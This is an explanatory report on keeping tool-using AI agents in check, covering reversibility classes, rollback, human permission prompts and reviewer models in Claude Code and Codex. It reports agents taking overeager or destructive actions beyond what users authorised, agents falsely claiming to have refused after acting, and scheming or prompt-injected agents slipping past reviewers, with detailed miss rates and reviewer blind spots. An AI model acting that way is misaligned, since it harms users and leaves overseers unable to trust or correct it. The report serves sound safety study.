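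The original penalty also has a deeper problem because it measures what the *agent* can still achieve. If the joinery firm's assistant emails the customer list to a stranger, it can still pursue almost any goal as well as before, so the penalty would be close to zero. Turner and colleagues noted that the agent's estimates might miss distant effects. For an office assistant, these effects include some of the most serious harms.

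### Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them

*Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here are for the joinery firm.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read an invoice |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private spreadsheet after saving a copy |
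| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Order timber with a £20 cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change who can log in to the accounts |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Email the customer list to a stranger |

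These classes leave out severity, but Huang and Zhou's approval gate sorts actions by both reversibility and severity. It first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

Assigning the classes is harder than defining them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, developers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* compared these marks with its own draft labels for 481 tools. The marks and labels implied different classes for 118 tools, and for 61 of those, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. The draft labels are not a reliable standard either. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. The AI suggested classing a browser's search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option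 that saves the results to a file.

A system can also look for a way to undo an action when the agent proposes it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), experts write down which tools reverse which others. Before each tool call that would change something, the software searches for a sequence of calls that would undo it, scores each step from 0 to 1, and blocks the original call if the lowest score is below 0.8. If the experts are fully confident that cancelling a booking undoes it with a loss of 10%, the score is 0.9 and the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 30%, the score is 0.7 and the software blocks the booking.

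They tested this with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. With the retailer, it fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so these results can't show whether the blocks were worthwhile. The results do suggest that a fixed rule against irreversible actions hinders agents more as they improve, because a stronger agent would have carried out more of the blocked requests correctly.

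### Previews, staging and rollback

Designers can also change the tools so that fewer actions take effect immediately. The simplest method is a dry run, in which a tool shows what it would do without doing it. Both file-edit previews tested in *Can You Undo It?* left the file unchanged, so a single setting can change a call's class.

Staging goes further by holding back an agent's actions until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software checks the edits and messages together, then releases or discards them all.

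Cordon catches harm that isn't visible in any single step. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may expose the key. Cordon records the sources of each result, so it can treat the summary as sensitive even if the key no longer appears word for word. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built Cordon to detect such problems, so the margin would probably be smaller on a random sample of work.

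Other systems let the agent act and then reverse the damage. Kang and colleagues describe two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context together with its environment, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

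An agent's context is only data, so software can always restore it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts this with changes to the outside world, which software can reverse only if the tools allow it. For example, an agent can recall an email more easily if the mail tool waits ten minutes before sending it, regardless of how capable the model is.

Even a working undo command can do harm. *Can You Undo It?* tested what happens if a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Undoing the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph, and left the file alone if both had edited the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database would still have passed a check against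 its original state, because it looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

Rollback also seems to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and systems that reverse outside effects were rarer still. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed tool access and only 2 clearly showed recovery, although companies may have recovery methods they do not publish.

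### Sending one file

Suppose the joinery firm's assistant has a tool for sending files. Sending a published price list to a customer is harmless, even though nobody can undo it. Sending the same person a spreadsheet of customers' bank details could do serious harm. If the assistant sends a file to the firm's own backup folder instead, it can delete the copy.

Ownership also matters. The firm can decide to share its own drawings, but if an architect supplied others in confidence, the firm needs the architect's approval to share them. The tool and file type could be the same in all of these cases.

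An action's risk also depends on what the agent has already read. *Can You Undo It?* describes a guard that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. The paper replayed recorded runs, some containing attacks, and could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. The entire gain came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, since a web address can carry data out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule, so it added little to the reviewer's workload but did not reduce it.

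### What rules can settle

Rules work well for facts that software can check, such as whether an address is on the approved list, whether a saved copy of a file exists, whether anyone has edited the file since the copy was made, and how much the agent has spent this week. These checks do not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Rules can also treat every unfamiliar tool as irreversible until somebody classifies it.

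That independence matters because agents can misreport what they did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when they should not act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The benchmark tests a broader skill than telling reversible actions from irreversible ones.

Judgement is still necessary for decisions that depend on what people want or would mind. The firm cannot tell from a list of approved addresses whether a drawing is the one the customer asked for, or whether a summary reveals something confidential. It can set a budget for cancellation fees, but someone has to decide whether correcting an order is worth a late delivery. The firm could let the assistant send a drawing automatically if both the drawing and the address match the customer's order. Any other file would wait in the outbox until a reviewer had checked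 the file and the recipient together.

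## What human approval catches: permission prompts in Claude Code

Holding an action for review helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Some of the most direct evidence on how often reviewers notice problems comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of these permission prompts.

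### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

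The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's reviewer model, a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
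| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the model and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the model alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did not make up for the model's failures.

The test environment probably lowered the human catch rate. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do any harm there. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The dangerous command may also have been unrelated to the task, which would have made it easier for both the testers and the model to spot.

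Anthropic makes the product and published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the model. It gives only catch rates for this experiment, but a full comparison also needs false-positive rates, because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the model still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

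These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers working on code they care about. But the limits probably do not explain the whole gap, since the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the model.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. The figures may overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click through prompts quickly are also more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

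Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If showing fewer prompts only kept people as alert as they were at the start, they would still approve about the same share.

Another explanation comes from research on automation, which *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces back to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating routine work leaves people to supervise it, but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies described complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less closely, and automation bias, in which they defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. Neither requires a long session. A developer who has used an agent for months without a disaster may start the day expecting, nearly always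 correctly, that the next command will be fine.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 programmers, who each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need to look again. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

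In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success may be enough to undo the effect of a visible failure.

### How users avoid the prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove that they are inattentive, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

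Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid permission prompts. One is a sandbox, a technically enforced area in which the agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. The other is a setting that turns off every prompt. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with that setting on, and 62% of users had at some point either used it or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

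Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had also created a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

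These habits have consequences outside Anthropic's data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers may have intended to do the same, but few did.

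Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. With the reviewer model, the figure was 2.4%. This result is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates apply only to flagged sessions.

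### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

People can judge a plan better than a single command, because they know what they want done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to classify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When people are prompted to approve a single command, they are reviewing a kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

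Some commands are also impossible to judge from the prompt. Running setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

The gap is good evidence that people engage more with plans, but it does not show how often they catch harmful ones. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic did not measure how many harmful plans they approved. A later command can also depart from a sensible plan. If the joinery firm's assistant proposes to pay this month's timber invoices, the owner may remember that one is in dispute. But the owner cannot tell from the plan that the assistant will copy an account number wrongly, so the payment needs a separate check.

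Shi and DiFranzo recommend such checks when a change would be consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action would affect someone other than the user. Only 6 of the 63 papers and documents they examined clearly showed where an agent's checkpoints were.

### A million tool calls

Irreversible actions are rare enough for people to check them separately, at least in the data that Anthropic published in February 2026. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way.

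Claude made these judgements itself. It read each tool call with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then scored the risk from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). It scored autonomy on a similar scale. The researchers did not define every score, but relied on Claude's general judgement. They then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and planting code that steals access keys 6.0.

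Such scores are better for comparing groups of actions than for measuring danger. An average can also hide one disastrous action among thousands of harmless ones. The researchers could not always tell whether an action was real, and they believe many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

They treat the 73% as an upper bound. When they checked Claude's classifications by hand, the ones that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but some that found involvement were wrong. Involvement is also a much looser standard than approval of the particular action.

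Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People may be least involved where problems are hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 agent users rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, although these ratings are opinions and don't measure what the users caught.

The same research found that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions but also interrupt more often than beginners. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore steer the work rather than prevent harm.

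Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The later experiment supports that advice. But the ability to interrupt an agent is a poor replacement for approval when a single command can delete a database before anyone reacts.

### When a review is worth the effort

The break-even formula from the LookOut calculation shows how much a low catch rate matters. Review pays when *qdH* > *c*, so the possible loss *H* must exceed *c*/(*qd*). Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and each review takes 50 cents' worth of a developer's time.

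| Reviewer | Catch rate | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | $500 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | about $2,900 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | about $3,700 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $10,000 |

Each review takes 50 cents' worth of time. If a bad command would destroy a file that costs $200 to recreate, even a perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of less than 50 cents, so the review isn't worthwhile. If the command would wipe a database worth $50,000, a review is worthwhile even from the tired tester, because it prevents an expected loss of $2.50.

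These figures assume that every command is equally risky. If software sent a person only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, someone who now sees 50 prompts would usually see one or none, and their catch rate might stay near 17%. If one in 100 of those actions were harmful, review would be worth its cost when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $290. The saving depends on the software recognising irreversible actions.

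*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly concludes that sending a person more actions to review can make the whole system less safe. It simulates fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

### Prompts that people read

Reviewers can catch more bad actions when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

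With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe actions. The share fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. It was 24% with a fourth design, which linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Only 20 people used each design, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the benefit of adding information is much clearer than the benefit of organising it.

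With the most informative prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, participants reported a much heavier workload, and they approved 86% of harmless actions instead of 92%. If 16 seconds are worth 50 cents, the extra time is worth about 52 cents. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the extra time is worthwhile only if a harmful action could cost more than about $1,700, even before counting the harmless actions people reject. This prompt would suit a large payment or a file leaving the company, but not every shell command.

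Even the conventional prompt had a catch rate of 45%, more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. This is probably partly because half of the actions were unsafe and reviewing them was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command while working on something else, which is closer to ordinary work.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help people block more unauthorised actions in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 were overeager, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. People who were asked about every action blocked 60% of the overeager ones. In another group, a model let routine actions through and referred the other 10 to the user,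 including all 7 overeager ones. These users still approved almost half of the overeager actions, blocking 54%.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40%. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the overeager actions they were asked about. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy with. But over a third of those asked to approve each action let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue, so the study provides little evidence on whether fewer prompts would help a developer who sees hundreds.

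The timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach from single decisions to long tasks. Its method places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the later steps. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The method does not account for how serious an error would be, so a payment in the middle of a task would still need its own checkpoint.

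*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 303 people, that fewer than one in ten noticed when an attacker had compromised their agent, and that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. Feedback may also help. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results, they fixed 51% in the next three, though practice could explain some of the improvement. A firm could test whether feedback helps by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request among the real ones and telling reviewers whether they caught it.

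Commercial agents have adopted few of these ideas. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the agents still rely heavily on repeated prompts, and that the only alternative is often a reviewer model that users have little or no control over.

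## Replacing the human approver with a model: Claude Code and Codex

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a reviewer model to approve actions that users had been approving with little attention. Anthropic first released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March, and OpenAI added Auto-review to its coding agent, Codex, in April. Claude Code sends the reviewer most commands, wherever they run, while Codex keeps the agent in a sandbox and sends the reviewer only requests to go outside it.

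### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, and keeps an internal log of both. In one case, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, and specific commands the user has already allowed. These run without review. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

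The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere on the computer, and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode uses the extra computation only on suspicious ones.

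In both stages, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, its explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. Tool outputs are risky because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's text and tool outputs in a test, the reviewer got worse at judging overeager actions. A reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

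This restriction has a drawback. Suppose the joinery firm's owner tells the assistant to cancel "my timber order", and the assistant proposes to cancel order 4812. The reviewer can't see the list of orders, so it can't tell whether the assistant looked up the right number or guessed.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, in four groups.

| Group | What it covers | Equivalent at the joinery firm |
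|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Irreversible deletion, or sending internal data outside | Emailing the customer list to a stranger |
| Degrade security | Turning off logs, or leaving a permanent way into the system | Switching off the bank's payment alerts |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from unknown sources, or searching for usable passwords | Trying a password found in an old email |
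| Bypass review or affect others | Skipping a required check, or changing shared resources | Paying an invoice that the accountant has put on hold |

A few narrow exceptions apply, and a user's clear request can also authorise many of these actions. Under the reviewer's strict instructions on consent, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" is only a question.

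When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After 3 consecutive denials, or 20 in total, the software returns control to a person, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

### What Anthropic measured

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

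| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Generated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had stopped. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 10,000 actions the reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 overeager ones and block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistaken. That is tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after a mistaken block, as Anthropic says is usually the case.

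The 17% figure represents only about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code). The agent then tries to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history, and the reviewer treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

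The reviewer's misses also weaken the limit on consecutive denials. If an agent tried three different ways of taking the same harmful step, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

Among the flagged sessions from May and June, serious unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

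However, the comparison covers only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode. The rate of harm per session is also unknown, because Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Together with the study of paid testers, the data still make it likely that auto mode is safer than approval by an inattentive user, but they are much weaker evidence about how it compares with approval by a careful one.

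### A wider default

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information and restricted what users can override. The reviewer's input now includes whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. The reviewer also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public. Users can no longer authorise some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Outside testers and both companies have found attacks that get past these reviewers, and the companies have strengthened the reviewers in response.

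Auto mode became the default for Claude Code on several plans in August. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations configured for health data. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the software denies the action. Anthropic also warns there that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

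### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

Codex's sandbox limits the agent before any reviewer gets involved. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It has to ask before doing anything else. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain how OpenAI replaced the person who answers these requests with a separate agent. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists sandboxing as optional extra protection in auto mode.

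Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to 3. The exact ratio depends on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

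These numbers show how much time Auto-review saves, but not how many harmful actions it approved. If all seven denials were correct and it catches 90% of harmful requests, we would expect fewer than one of the 713 approved actions to be harmful. If it catches only half, we would expect about seven.

OpenAI used artificial cases to estimate Auto-review's catch rate, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. That rate for prompt injection covers three kinds of attack, and it fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses minor. On a set of hard monitoring cases, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the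 runs, an easier standard than stopping each harmful action.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are not necessarily mistakes, since users also approve dangerous commands.

OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that sees more than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and can look things up, but it does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It could therefore check whose order number 4812 is, but it also reads material that an attacker may have written. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 consecutive denials, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

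Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox. If the joinery firm's only copy of its accounts is in the agent's working folder, the agent can overwrite it without asking anyone. The firm has to prevent this when it sets the boundary.

Trębacz and colleagues also state that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other safeguards, including monitoring the model's reasoning. Auto mode has a similar gap, because its reviewer does not check edits inside the project.

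### Why a stress test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately vague requests. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks in simulated computer systems, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. A user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some of the jobs belonged to a colleague. They compared each action that changed something with a list of permitted targets. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the list, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%.

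Part of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the reviewer never saw. In 51 of the 115 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data instead. The exemption makes sense for program code, but in these tasks the files controlled a running system. Excluding those cases, the reviewer missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it saw.

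The choice of cases matters more. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and someone had recognised each as a problem. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, often with almost identical names, so the reviewer had to judge exactly what the user had authorised. Anthropic had already identified that judgement as the reviewer's main weakness. Ji and colleagues do not consider the two rates directly comparable.

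In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

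Ji and colleagues described their list of permitted targets as a mechanical application of the request, but Yang and colleagues' analysis makes that hard to accept for many of the tasks. The 81% is therefore best understood as the rate at which auto mode let the agent act on a wrong guess when the user had left the limits unclear. It is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday work. Still, people do give vague instructions, and a cautious reviewer could have blocked the guess or referred it to the user.

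### Stating the rules

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions missed: original request | With rules stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

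The table should not be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent. The results for Claude Code are also noisy. Without the added rules, its reviewer judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. But the improvement from stating the rules is much larger than this variation.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not reliably help when the rules were missing. Codex missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a final judgement and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out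 what users intended. Both findings can be true, because greater ability doesn't reveal a rule that nobody has stated.

Clear rules helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action. This suggests that the joinery firm should first improve its instructions. For example, "Pay the overdue timber invoices" could become "pay overdue invoices from approved timber suppliers, except any that we have disputed".

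The researchers took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were always complete. Real users will leave some rules out. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, people who wrote standing rules mostly chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which removes one way a missing rule might be noticed.

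Even complete rules are not enough if the reviewer cannot identify what an action affects. In the same test, run on several models, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them, even though the researchers had stated the rules in both cases. Hiding tool outputs, as Anthropic does, protects the reviewer from planted instructions but makes some kinds of mistake much harder to catch.

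Codex's reviewer had a different problem. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving an action for those reasons may be reasonable if the user owns the affected files, but may not be if the action cancels a colleague's job.

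### Mistakes that the agent and reviewer share

The main argument for a model reviewer is that it does not tire and can examine every action cheaply. Trębacz and colleagues add that the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This is a good reason to separate the two jobs, even if the same model does both.

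Separating the reviewer from the agent is less useful if both make the same mistakes. In November, Claude Code's default reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5, which often checks a more capable Claude model. Experiments with weaker overseers examine this difficulty. If Sonnet is unavailable, Claude Code usually uses the agent's own model as the reviewer. If the agent then interprets "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the reviewer may interpret it the same way.

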